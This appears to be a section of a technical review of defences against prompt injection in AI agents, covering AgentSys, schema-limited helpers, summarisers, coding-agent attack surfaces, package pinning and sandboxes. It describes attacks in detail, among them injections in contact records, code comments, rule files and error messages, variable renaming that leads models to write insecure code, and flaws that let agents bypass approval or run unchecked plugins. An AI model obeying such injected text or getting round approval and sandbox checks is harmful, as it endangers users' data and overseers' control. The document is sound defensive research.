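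### How AgentSys reads a tool result

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, uses helpers for every tool call in a general-purpose agent. The planner, which they call the main agent, handles a call in six steps:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares the fields it wants back, before the tool runs.
2. The tool's raw result goes to a new worker, a short-lived helper. The worker also receives the declared fields and a list of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
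3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs more information, it can call other tools, and each of those calls gets its own worker.
4. Before a worker makes a call that could change something, such as sending an email, a model called the validator allows or denies it. The validator sees the user's request, the list of earlier calls and the proposed call, but no raw results.
5. If the validator denies the call, another model, the sanitiser, deletes anything that looks like an instruction from the raw result, and the worker starts again with the same fields. After a limited number of retries, the worker returns an error.
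6. A parser, which is ordinary software, checks that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. If it is, the main agent receives the answer, and the system discards the worker's context.

Suppose a user asks the agent to invite the project team to a meeting. The main agent calls a contacts tool and declares the output it needs, which is a list of colleagues with each name and email address as text. The tool returns full records with phone numbers, postal addresses and comments. One comment contains an attacker's instruction to forward the user's files. The isolated helper model copies the names and email addresses into the list, and the main agent sends the invitations without receiving the comment.

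The worker might instead follow the comment and try to forward the files. The validator compares this call with the user's request and should deny it. The sanitiser then removes the instruction, and the worker tries again. The extraction step that Yu and colleagues tested also cuts a tool result down to the needed data, but an AgentSys worker can call tools, so it also needs a validator.

### What still gets through

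Wen and colleagues argue that a malicious tool result can't expand what the main agent receives, because the main agent has already declared the fields it expects. But the parser accepts any valid JSON, even if its fields don't match the declaration, so a worker that obeys an injection could add an extra field for comments and the main agent would read it. *SPA* describes a stricter system, in which the quarantined model has no tools and the API forces each reply to fit the declared schema.

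Even a strict check wouldn't make the name field safe. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can put an instruction after a real name, and a text field can hold far more than a yes/no answer. The email address could also be the attacker's. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so it wouldn't stop the main agent from sending the invitation there.

The validator is also only partly isolated from the attacker. It never sees a raw result, but it sees the inputs to the proposed call, and these come from a worker that has read the attacker's text. An injection could therefore reach the validator in the body of an email the worker proposes to send.

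Calls that only read data skip the validator. A model identifies in advance which tools can change something, and includes any doubtful cases. A tool that fetches web pages would probably count as read-only, even though the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site.

### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.66% to 0.78%. Benign utility rose slightly, from 63.54% to 64.36%, and utility under attack rose from 48.27% to 52.87%. On ASB, the broader benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.25%. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens, 3.25 million compared with 0.82 million without it.

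Wen and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test on five other models. Their percentages give four application areas equal weight, although the office area has 40 of the 97 tasks and banking has 16. The task counts below are calculated from their results for each area and weight every task equally.

| Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, AgentSys | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSys |
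|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.54% | 64.36% | 66 | 64 | 30.66% | 0.78% |
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 76.68% | 67 | 73 | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% | 74.87% | 82 | 72 | 3.79% | 0.28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% | 84.12% | 86 | 79 | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% | 72.68% | 69 | 69 | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.15% | 26.40% | 38 | 21 | 14.11% | 3.45% |

Attack success fell sharply on every model. The gain in utility on GPT-4o-mini comes from how the scores were averaged. AgentSys completed five more travel and chat tasks but seven fewer office and banking tasks, or two fewer in total. Only GPT-4o clearly completed more tasks with the defence.

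Another flaw in the comparison for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o is that the undefended results probably come from an older version of the benchmark. The attack success rates in the office area fit 240 attacks without the defence and 560 with it. A difference in versions can't explain a fall from 30.66% to 0.78%, but it is a good reason not to read much into a 0.82 percentage point change in utility.

GPT-5.1 is the newest of the six models and had the least room for improvement. AgentSys lowered its attack success rate by 3.5 percentage points but also reduced the number of tasks it completed from 82 to 72. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but less so for one that only drafts replies for the user to check.

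### Attackers who know the design

Wen and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. In the first, they wrote an injection by hand that asked the worker to add an extra field to its answer, which the parser does not check for. The attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43%. In the second, an attacking model rewrote the injection after each failure, which raised the rate to 2.06%.

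The number of successful attacks rose from six of 949 to nine and then 13. Ten of the 13 were in banking, where the success rate reached 6.94%. Banking is probably more exposed because the agent must take account numbers and amounts from the material it reads, and one false value is enough to misdirect a payment.

These increases are small, but the tests used one older model and fairly modest attackers. Gray Swan's attacker for coding agents improved greatly with longer training, and an attacker trained against AgentSys might too.

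### What isolation costs

Wen and colleagues present AgentSys as a defence that slightly improves utility. They also tested versions with parts removed, again on GPT-4o-mini, and the results show the effect of isolation separately from that of the other parts.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Isolated workers alone | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
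| Workers and validator, no retries | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
| Workers, with every result sanitised | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation provides most of the security. Without it, attack success rises to 8.62%, partly because an injection that enters the main agent's context stays there for every later step. But isolation alone lowers benign utility by more than seven percentage points. The full system matches the undefended agent's benign utility only because the validator and sanitiser together make up the loss.

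It isn't clear why they would help when there is no attack, but the reason may be that workers aren't given the user's request and sometimes take unnecessary actions. The validator has the request, so it can stop such an action and have the worker start again. Wen and colleagues say that the sanitiser lets workers recover from contaminated results, but this explanation is less likely because benign tasks contain no such results.

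AgentSys may also help the main agent by keeping its context short. The undefended agent's utility was 63.54%, with 44.46 percentage points from tasks that needed up to three tool calls and 19.08 from longer ones. With AgentSys, those figures were 39.78 and 24.58, a loss of almost five points on short tasks and a gain of more than five on long ones. A stronger model copes better with a long context and so gains less from a shorter one, which would fit the loss on GPT-5.1.

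Fields are also hard to declare for open-ended requests. If a user asks whether anything in a contract looks worrying, the main agent can't name a field for a clause it doesn't expect. It can declare a text field for "concerns", but then whoever drafted the contract can use that field to pass a whole sentence to the main agent.

### Fields that can't hold text

Jacob and colleagues solve the problem of text fields by allowing only numbers, true/false values and fixed choices, a format that the model provider's software enforces. They built three agents to see how much work such agents could still do.

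The shopping agent receives median review scores and a score for how relevant the reviews are to the product. It also receives the number of reviews, so it can detect when there are too few to rely on.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Its helper reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, chosen from fixed slots. The location and description go into a variable that the planner can add to the calendar but can't read. A model isolated from the helper writes the replies.

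Bug reports are harder, because they usually explain a problem in words. A helper explores a copy of the software and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A second model, which hasn't read the report, proposes three repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has read the report chooses one, but returns only its number. The coding agent then carries out that plan on a clean copy of the software. An attacker who wrote the report can point to the wrong lines or make the judge choose the worst plan, but can't write a plan.

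None of the attacks succeeded against these designs, as their construction guarantees. In the tests, a malicious reviewer tried to stop a purchase, a correspondent tried to obtain private calendar entries, and a bug report tried to make the agent create an unrelated file. However, a developer has to work out the fields carefully for each kind of task, whereas AgentSys lets the main agent declare new fields as it runs, at the risk of allowing text in them.

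### Summaries in ordinary prose

A helper that writes a summary needs no schema. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *ORBIT* as one of four defences for multi-agent systems. A quarantined model summarises every tool result, and the model that can call tools reads the summary instead of the result. The summariser's instructions are to ignore any orders in the text, describe them neutrally, copy only short facts such as file names and numbers, and add a warning if something looks suspicious.

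A summary is a much weaker barrier than a schema because no software checks it. The protection depends on a model following its instructions while it reads text written to make it do something else.

Summaries also made the agents less useful. GPT-5.4 agents working on several software problems at once solved 55.5% of them without a defence and 46.5% with summaries. Hagag and colleagues compared results on the same sets of problems and found an average loss of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). The other three defences, a security warning in the prompt and two kinds of monitoring, caused no measurable loss on these tasks. Coding agents probably did worse with summaries because they often need the exact wording of an error message or a line of code. In a browser, GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 90.5% to 80.8%, but with only 52 tasks this difference could be due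 to chance.

The security experiments provide little evidence about prompt injection, because they covered harmful requests from users, compromised agents and collusion between agents. One result is still relevant. When users asked GPT-4o agents for malware, the summariser lowered the success rate only from 11.2% to 8.8%, which is within the margin of error. Hagag and colleagues explain that a summary removes injected instructions but keeps what the code does. A false statement presented as an ordinary fact, such as a new bank account number in an invoice, would probably survive summarising for the same reason.

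### Trusting the report more than the page

A sub-agent (a helper that works for another agent) can protect the main agent by returning structured facts instead of raw text. But Anthropic warned in May 2026 that a sub-agent's report can be more dangerous than the page it came from if the main agent trusts it more. If the main agent gives the facts extra trust because they come from its own helper, an attacker who controls the page can exploit that trust. For example, the main agent may distrust a stranger's web page that says a payment has been approved, yet act on a field marked "approved: yes".

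Models respond differently to the same kind of attack depending on where the text appears. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was most susceptible to injections in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to those in shared documents and calendars. Models may scrutinise messages from other agents even less. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when another agent made it.

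*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how a coordinating agent chooses between sub-agents that disagree. In each of its 1,890 tasks, one sub-agent had a risky goal and three worked for the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the coordinator still followed it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 systems. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the figure was 48.6% in one software setup and 55.4% in another. When the coordinator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

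The 72.0% applies only to runs in which a contradiction came up. In 760 of 27,826 runs, Mao and colleagues recorded a risky sub-agent keeping control after a contradiction. They deliberately gave the sub-agents risky goals and didn't limit the reports to declared fields, so the result doesn't measure how a planner would treat an AgentSys worker. It does suggest that adding a second helper to check the first may achieve little, because the planner can receive the correction and ignore it.

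Mao and colleagues found that the coordinator's choice also depended on how the sub-agents were described, including whether they appeared to belong to the coordinator's own model family. When they swapped the family labels, the coordinator obtained the risky answer nearly three times as often. Hiding these labels helped most consistently of the three defences they tried. Asking the coordinator to verify before acting helped only when the surrounding software gave it enough evidence to check.

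A safer rule is to trust a report no more than the least trustworthy thing the helper read, which is how CaMeL's labels work. Applied strictly, this rule can undo the benefit of having a helper, because if reading a report counts as reading the page, a cautious policy will take away the planner's tools either way. Policies that depend on data types, like those in FIDES, can avoid this. In the meeting example, the agent could book a room from the number of colleagues returned, keep their names in a variable it can't read, and have software check each address against the company directory before sending any invitation.

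## Restricting repository files, dependencies and documentation for coding agents

A helper model can reduce a page of contact records to a list of names and addresses, but coding agents are harder to protect this way because they often need the exact text of a file or error message. They also read a lot of text that the developer didn't choose to show them, and the packages they install can run code as well as supply text.

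### What a coding agent reads unasked

When a developer asks for a new function, a coding assistant sends the model the request along with the surrounding code, and often code from related files, so that the model can follow the project's conventions. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven assistants and intercepted their network traffic to see what they sent. All seven automatically added code from the current file. All but Continue also used code from other files in the project, and GitHub Copilot and Cody used code from other projects too.

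None of the seven assistants let developers view, limit or log what it had gathered. Developers could add files by hand, but they couldn't exclude files the assistant had chosen. The model received all the snippets as one text, with nothing to show who had written each. Some of these assistants may have added controls since 2025.

Agents that run commands and use outside services read still more. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, messages and ordinary repository files, along with rule files, which tell an agent how to work on a project, and skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. The assistant Windsurf added file names to its prompt, so a malicious name could make it leak data. An agent repairing a failing test might read the issue that reported the problem, a library's documentation and the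 test's error message, all by different authors.

Rule files are especially useful to attackers because agents are supposed to obey them. Liu and colleagues placed malicious rule files in five real codebases, then gave ordinary tasks to the coding assistants Cursor and Copilot. Across 314 attacks, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Newer models would probably resist more often. Blocking access to the command line didn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant could write the attacker's commands into source code that the developer would later run.

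### An attack without instructions

Štorek and colleagues also showed that an attacker can influence the code a model writes without giving it any instructions. In their demonstration, an attacker with commit access to a shared web application renamed one variable, which didn't change how the application behaved. But when another developer asked Copilot to write a search page, it produced code vulnerable to SQL injection, whereas with the original name it had produced a safe version. Copilot's filter for insecure code missed the flaw. GitHub has since fixed this particular case.

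The researchers then tested eight models on standard programming problems. Each model had to write a function after seeing three others, supposedly from the same project. A search program renamed variables and functions in those three until the model got the new function wrong, combining the changes that most reduced the model's confidence. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that the renaming made wrong, averaged 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for security flaws. Against GPT-4.1, the rates for bugs were 81.82% on one set of problems and 40.69% on another, and the rate for security flaws was 50%.

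These rates are high partly because the attacker could try many changes. Against GPT-4.1, the search averaged 150 to 233 model queries for bugs and 4,144 for security flaws. A real attacker would also have to predict which code the assistant will gather, and to reproduce the victim's setup closely enough for the attack to work there too. The set of security problems was small, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

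The resulting errors are hard to notice, though. For 48.72% of the problems in one set, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. The security flaws were mostly missing checks, so a reviewer would have had to notice that a check was absent.

Neither filtering for instructions nor removing comments can stop this attack. Including fewer files in the context would help only if it left out the renamed variable. In the Copilot case, the variable was in the file the developer was editing, and the attack still worked when the researchers moved it to another file and imported it. Replacing every name with a meaningless one would remove the attacker's influence, but Štorek and colleagues warn that it can make the generated code much worse. A log of the gathered context could at least help an investigator trace the flaw to the renaming.

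### Instructions in comments

Comments are a more obvious place for an injection, since they are ordinary prose and don't affect how the program runs. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten open-weight models 700 unfinished pieces of a web application, each with a comment describing an insecure way to complete the code. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness that automatic detectors rated medium or worse. On 700 ordinary programming tasks, the figure was 1.7% to 5.1%.

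The gap exaggerates the effect of a planted comment. The user's request was to complete the parts marked by such comments, so a model that followed the comment was also following the request. In every attack task, user input also reached something sensitive, such as a database query, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for a security flaw. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate the effect of the comment. A fairer test would use the same unfinished code with and without the comment, and a request that didn't mention it.

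The comments also stated the insecure goal plainly. Attackers who want to avoid notice would have to be subtler, which may lower their success rate. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) found that direct insecure instructions worked 80% of the time on GPT-4, a much older model, while vague hints worked only 10% of the time.

Removing comments from third-party code before the model reads it would stop this attack when the comment comes from a library or a forum post. Removing them from the developer's own files isn't safe, because a comment there may describe the work the agent is meant to do. A list of approved sources would exclude the forum post but not a comment from a malicious colleague.

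Checking the generated code is a weaker substitute. Munir and colleagues found that Bandit, a common security scanner, flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable completions, and a language model flagged 71.0%. Together with a third tool, they flagged 78.4%. These figures are slightly too high because the same tools helped decide which completions counted as vulnerable.

### Instructions in error messages

An attacker can also inject an instruction through the output of something the agent runs. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied a project in which a developer's agent has to call a service that an attacker controls. The attacker can write the service's error messages but can't touch the developer's files or the agent's settings. When the agent calls the service, it receives an error message that presents the attacker's instruction as a fix for the problem.

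Fu and colleagues built the same to-do list application in four programming languages and tried ten attacks on five models. The attacks included sending fake credentials to an outside address, changing file permissions and installing a package of the attacker's choice. They succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Attacks on commercial agents succeeded less often, in 61.3% of trials on OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both agents used default settings that let them act without a person's approval.

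The commercial agents nearly always blocked three of the ten attacks. The messages in these three named sensitive commands or files, and when Fu and colleagues described the same actions in more general terms, the attacks succeeded in 33% to 73% of trials.

The most useful experiment kept the attacker's text identical and changed only where the agent found it. The researchers told the agent to look at the relevant material each time, so differences in the results don't come from the agent overlooking the text. Each percentage covers 45 trials of three attacks.

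| Where the agent found the text | Attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Models may have learned that they must act on errors, since debugging normally works that way. A test that plants injections only in documents could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

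Cleaning the repository beforehand would not have stopped these attacks, because the service sends the text only while the agent is running. A general warning about unsafe error messages did little to help, and attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against sensitive actions lowered these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

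Software could reduce each error to a few declared fields, such as an error code and a line number. This would remove the attacker's instruction, but also the explanation a developer often needs. Limits on particular actions would probably interfere less with a developer's work. Attempts to make the agent install the attacker's package succeeded in all 300 trials, and a list of permitted packages would have blocked them. Another attack made agents repeat a failing step 100 times and use between 2.7 million and 45 million tokens, while the normal task uses fewer than 10,000. The strict policy's rule against such loops stopped this attack completely without blocking any legitimate requests.

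### Approved sources and consent

A developer can avoid many malicious files by letting the agent load material only from approved sources. This matters most for skills. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

However, an approved source can later come under someone else's control. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report, describes an earlier investigation into 925 skills in use whose contents attackers could replace by taking over the repositories behind them. The company put the number of affected agents at 134,000. An approved list therefore needs to name a specific version of each skill, and someone has to review every update.

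A repository's project settings need a separate restriction because they can start programs, connect the agent to outside services or let it run commands without asking. Many coding tools therefore ask the developer whether to trust a new project. This works only if the tool ignores the project's settings until the developer answers. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious configuration file run code before the question appeared.

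The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own approval settings. In Copilot, an injection in a source file could make the assistant switch on automatic approval for its commands. Approval could also fail in other ways in Cursor, which has two such flaws with 2026 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. In versions before 2.0, a website with hidden instructions could make the assistant run commands without approval. In versions before 2.3, some commands built into the shell could run even when the list of permitted commands was empty.

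Even without such flaws, consent offers limited protection. Developers usually open a project because they want to work on it, so many will agree. Agreeing to load a project's settings also doesn't make its comments, issues or error messages safer.

### Cleaning code before the model reads it

CodeSentinel, a defence by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, removes suspicious material from code on its way to the model. It first splits the code into comments, text strings, names, and blocks that look important but have little connection to the rest of the program. Each piece then goes through up to three checks:

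1. Fixed rules look for common injection phrases, invisible characters and other obvious signs.
2. A small local model measures how improbable each piece is. This catches the strange character sequences that some automated attacks produce.
3. The system neutralises one piece at a time, for example by renaming a variable, and measures how much the local model's output changes.

The score for the third check is

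s(n) = JSD(π(X), π(X⁽ⁿ⁾))

Here X is the full context, X⁽ⁿ⁾ is the same context with piece n neutralised, and π gives the local model's probabilities for its next word or its verdict on the code. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A high score means the piece strongly influences the model. This check targets attacks like XOXO, which contain no suspicious wording.

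CodeSentinel neutralises the pieces it flags in a copy for the main model and leaves the repository unchanged. Cheng and colleagues tested it with attacks from six earlier studies, including XOXO. These are the attack success rates for three commercial models:

| Model | Without CodeSentinel | With CodeSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% |
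| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14% | 8.28% |

CodeSentinel prevented roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. On harmless code, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 6.23 percentage points to 89.88% in one benchmark, and the share of exact matches fell from 100% to 67.33% in another. Because the exact-match share started at 100%, it probably compares the code before and after cleaning, which would mean that CodeSentinel altered about a third of the harmless samples.

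The third check will unavoidably raise some false alarms because it measures how strongly text influences the model's output, not whether the text is malicious. A variable name that correctly leads the model to use a safe database function may also have a strong influence.

Attackers who know the design can evade it more often. Cheng and colleagues report that the detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.62 when an attacker placed copies of the same trigger in several places, so that neutralising any one copy changed little. They label the score inconsistently, but 0.82 matches their AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. If the score is AUROC, the system was only somewhat better than chance at recognising this attack.

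CodeSentinel also examines one context at a time. It doesn't fully handle triggers spread across many files or agents that work through many steps. To protect against the error messages in Fu and colleagues' tests, which resemble normal debugging advice, it would have to check every new result during the run.

### Treating code differently according to its origin

Developers could instead restrict code according to its origin. The agent would see the developer's own files in full, other people's code without comments, and third-party libraries only as a formal description. Štorek and colleagues consider it promising to process each source separately, but they argue that researchers first need to understand better how each one affects a model's output. That is true if one model reads everything, but software can remove comments from a library without anyone knowing how they would have affected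 the model.

The software needs a reliable way to identify who wrote each piece of text. The author's name in a repository's history isn't enough, because anyone making a change can usually enter any name. Signed changes or authenticated accounts are better evidence. The labels also have to stay attached to text when the agent copies it. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a compromised agent wrote the attacker's instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran the test, obeyed the instruction and wrote another such file. This continued through all five agents in the chain, on each of the three models tested. A system that trusted every file written by the developer's own agent would have missed the attack after the first step.

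For libraries, the formal description that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose is the strictest version of this approach. A quarantined model reads the documentation, and the coding agent sees only entries such as this one:

```
send_invoice(customer_id: integer, amount: decimal) -> boolean
```

The entry gives the function's name, its two inputs and the type of result. It has no field that could hold an injected paragraph from the documentation. The agent also loses any useful explanation, such as whether the amount is in pounds or pence, or whether calling the function twice sends two invoices. It could find out some of this by testing the function, but a test could send a real invoice. The loss is probably smallest for popular libraries, which the model's training data already covers, and largest for new or private ones.

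A formal description still contains names, and the XOXO results show that names alone can affect the code a model writes. A 30-character limit doesn't prevent this, since an ordinary variable name fits within it. The description therefore protects much better against instructions than against misleading names.

### Why packages need their own restrictions

A package, such as a library from a public registry, can harm a project through its code or its text. Some packages run code as soon as the agent installs them. The agent may also read the package's README file, comments, warnings and error messages. Restricting what the agent may install mainly addresses the danger from code, while cleaning the text and using formal descriptions address the danger from text.

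An allowlist limits installation to packages that the developer or company has approved. If software outside the model enforces it, the allowlist works even when an injection has led the agent to try to install something else. However, an agent that needs an unapproved library has to stop and ask, or write the code itself. For encryption or password handling, an unfamiliar library may be safer than code the agent writes in a hurry.

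A stricter option is to preinstall the packages a project needs and prevent the agent from installing more. This suits repairs to an existing program, where the list of libraries rarely changes, better than starting a new project or upgrading an old one. However, the agent can still read the text in the preinstalled packages when something goes wrong.

Developers can also set a minimum age for new releases. With a seven-day delay, an agent would never install a malicious release that the registry removed after three days. But the delay also holds back fixes for known security flaws by a week, so urgent fixes need an exception. It gives no protection against a malicious package that nobody examines during that week.

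A problem particular to language models is that they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers a package under an invented name, the next agent that makes the same mistake can install it. An allowlist prevents this because the invented name isn't on it. Requiring packages to be a minimum age helps only until the attacker's package is old enough. Checking that the package exists gives false reassurance once the attacker has registered it.

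Pinning fixes the exact version of a package that a project uses. The strongest pins include a hash, a short code calculated from the package's files that changes if the files do. A pin protects a project from later changes to the package, but not from a version that was already unsafe when it was pinned. If an agent makes up a package name that an attacker has registered, then installs and pins that package, the project will keep installing the attacker's package.

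Pinning a dependency doesn't remove an injection already in its README, so the agent will see the same injection every time it reads the file. A reviewer who approved the package may have looked for malicious code and ignored a paragraph of odd advice because prose in a README can't run, but an agent can still act on it. Pinned code can also fetch text from a server and print it as a warning or an error. The attacker can then change what the agent reads at any time, while the code still matches its hash.

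### Pins that the agents did not check

Agents also have their own packages, called plugins, which add instructions, tools and code and usually come from online marketplaces. A careful marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and pins it by its commit hash, which identifies a particular state of the plugin's repository. In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, had failed to enforce these pins.

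Each agent requested the version named in the pin but didn't check that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The marketplace would still list the reviewed version, and the pin would look correct. The new code would run with the developer's access, including to files and company systems. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that an agent with automatic updates enabled could install the malicious version without the user clicking anything.

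The attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that people had already installed, which narrows the danger considerably. But this is exactly when developers rely on a pin, and the takeovers of skill repositories suggest that the scenario is plausible. AIR Security sells its own marketplace and reports that its customers were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the flaw as serious. The flaw exists even if the company's estimate that millions of agents were exposed is wrong.

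A marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem because the missing check belonged in the agent. It could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI. The reliable solution is for the agent to check that the downloaded version matches the pinned one before running any of the plugin.

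Sakis reported on 21 September that the flaw had been fixed in Claude Code version 2.1.179 and Codex version 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix yet, and Gemini CLI would not receive one because Google had discontinued it. Users of an unfixed agent could reduce the risk by removing plugins they didn't need or by switching off automatic plugin updates, though without those updates they would miss legitimate security fixes.

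## Running the agent in a sandbox

An agent that reads enough untrusted content will probably obey an injection eventually, even if its developer has filtered the context and checked every plugin. A sandbox limits what the agent can do then. The operating system or other software outside the model enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers such sandboxes especially important for people who use cheaper models, which are easier to inject.

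A sandbox limits the damage an injected instruction can cause. It also reduces the agent's exposure to such instructions, because the agent can't read a file or web page that it can't reach. Some restrictions do both, while others mainly do one.

### What each restriction does

A file boundary can confine a coding agent to the project's folder. The agent then can't read an injection in a document elsewhere on the computer. If it obeys an injection inside the project, it still can't open the developer's private files or overwrite other work. Many sandboxes have separate rules for reading and writing. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, can have read-only access to a folder, or permission to edit files but not delete them. Restricting only writes prevents some damage, but the agent can still read injections and secrets anywhere on the machine.

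Limiting network access also does both jobs. Without a connection, the agent can't fetch an attacker's web page or send stolen files to the attacker. Some products let the agent read web pages without a live connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex takes its web search results from a cache that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live pages. This makes it harder to send data out through a web request, and an attacker can't show the agent a newly written page. But a cached page may still contain an injection that was there when OpenAI saved it, and OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

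Keeping credentials outside the sandbox mainly limits harm. Codex's cloud service, for example, makes stored secrets available while it sets up the project, then deletes them before the agent starts. This is enough if only the setup needs them, for instance to download a private library. If the agent has to call a protected service during the task, a proxy (a program that relays network requests) can add the key as the request leaves the sandbox. Willison's tools work this way, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes secrets that Claude Code's cloud sessions can use without seeing them. An injection can't steal such a key, but it could still make the agent use it to delete records, so the key should permit as little as possible.

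A temporary environment disappears when the session ends, along with any damage to its files and any injection the agent saved in its notes. The agent also loses useful notes and has to reinstall its tools for the next session.

### Why permission prompts weren't enough

Claude Code originally relied on its user for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, which protects them only if they notice a problem in time.

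Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking for permission, and kept the prompts only for actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary. This reduced permission prompts by 84%. The figure measures interruptions rather than prevented attacks, but a user who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 is more likely to read each one.

A model can also judge the requests, as in Claude Code's auto mode. This mode blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an additional check inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

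### A container, a process sandbox and a virtual machine

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic compares the designs of three of its products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container, which gives a program its own files and processes on a shared machine. The container is on Anthropic's servers and lasts for one session. An injection can't reach the user's computer from there, but the agent also can't work on the user's local files or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic's main security concern with this design was protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate.

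Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and needs access to local files and programs. Its process sandbox uses operating system features to restrict the commands the agent runs, and it adds little delay. The weakness is that a program outside the sandbox determines whether to restrict each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can cause this program to run a command without restrictions.

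Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and the agent's settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because many office workers can't judge whether a command is safe.

| Design | Product | What an injection can damage directly | Startup cost | Must the user judge commands? |
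|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | claude.ai | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | No |
| Process sandbox | Claude Code | The local project | Very low | Yes |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork | The chosen folder | Starting a full virtual machine | No |

These limits apply before the user connects any outside services. If the agent can also send email, an injection may be able to make it do so from any of the three.

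At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside, a change it says made little difference to security. Willison also keeps the agent outside, because an agent that runs inside its own sandbox may be able to modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because the boundary is harder to audit.

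Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine. These programs connect the agent to other tools, and some need access to a database on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer isolates them, so a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

### Why filters could not stop the pasted prompt

These boundaries are necessary when the malicious instruction is in the user's own request. In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, a researcher's pasted prompt made Claude Code send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Filters for outside material would have missed the instruction, and a relevance filter would have kept it as part of the task. An isolated planner wouldn't have helped either, since it has to read the user's request. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

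An outbound network limit works here because it applies regardless of who requested a transfer or why. If the researcher's address isn't on the allowlist, the proxy blocks the transfer. A file boundary that excludes the credentials would stop the theft earlier, by preventing the agent from reading them.

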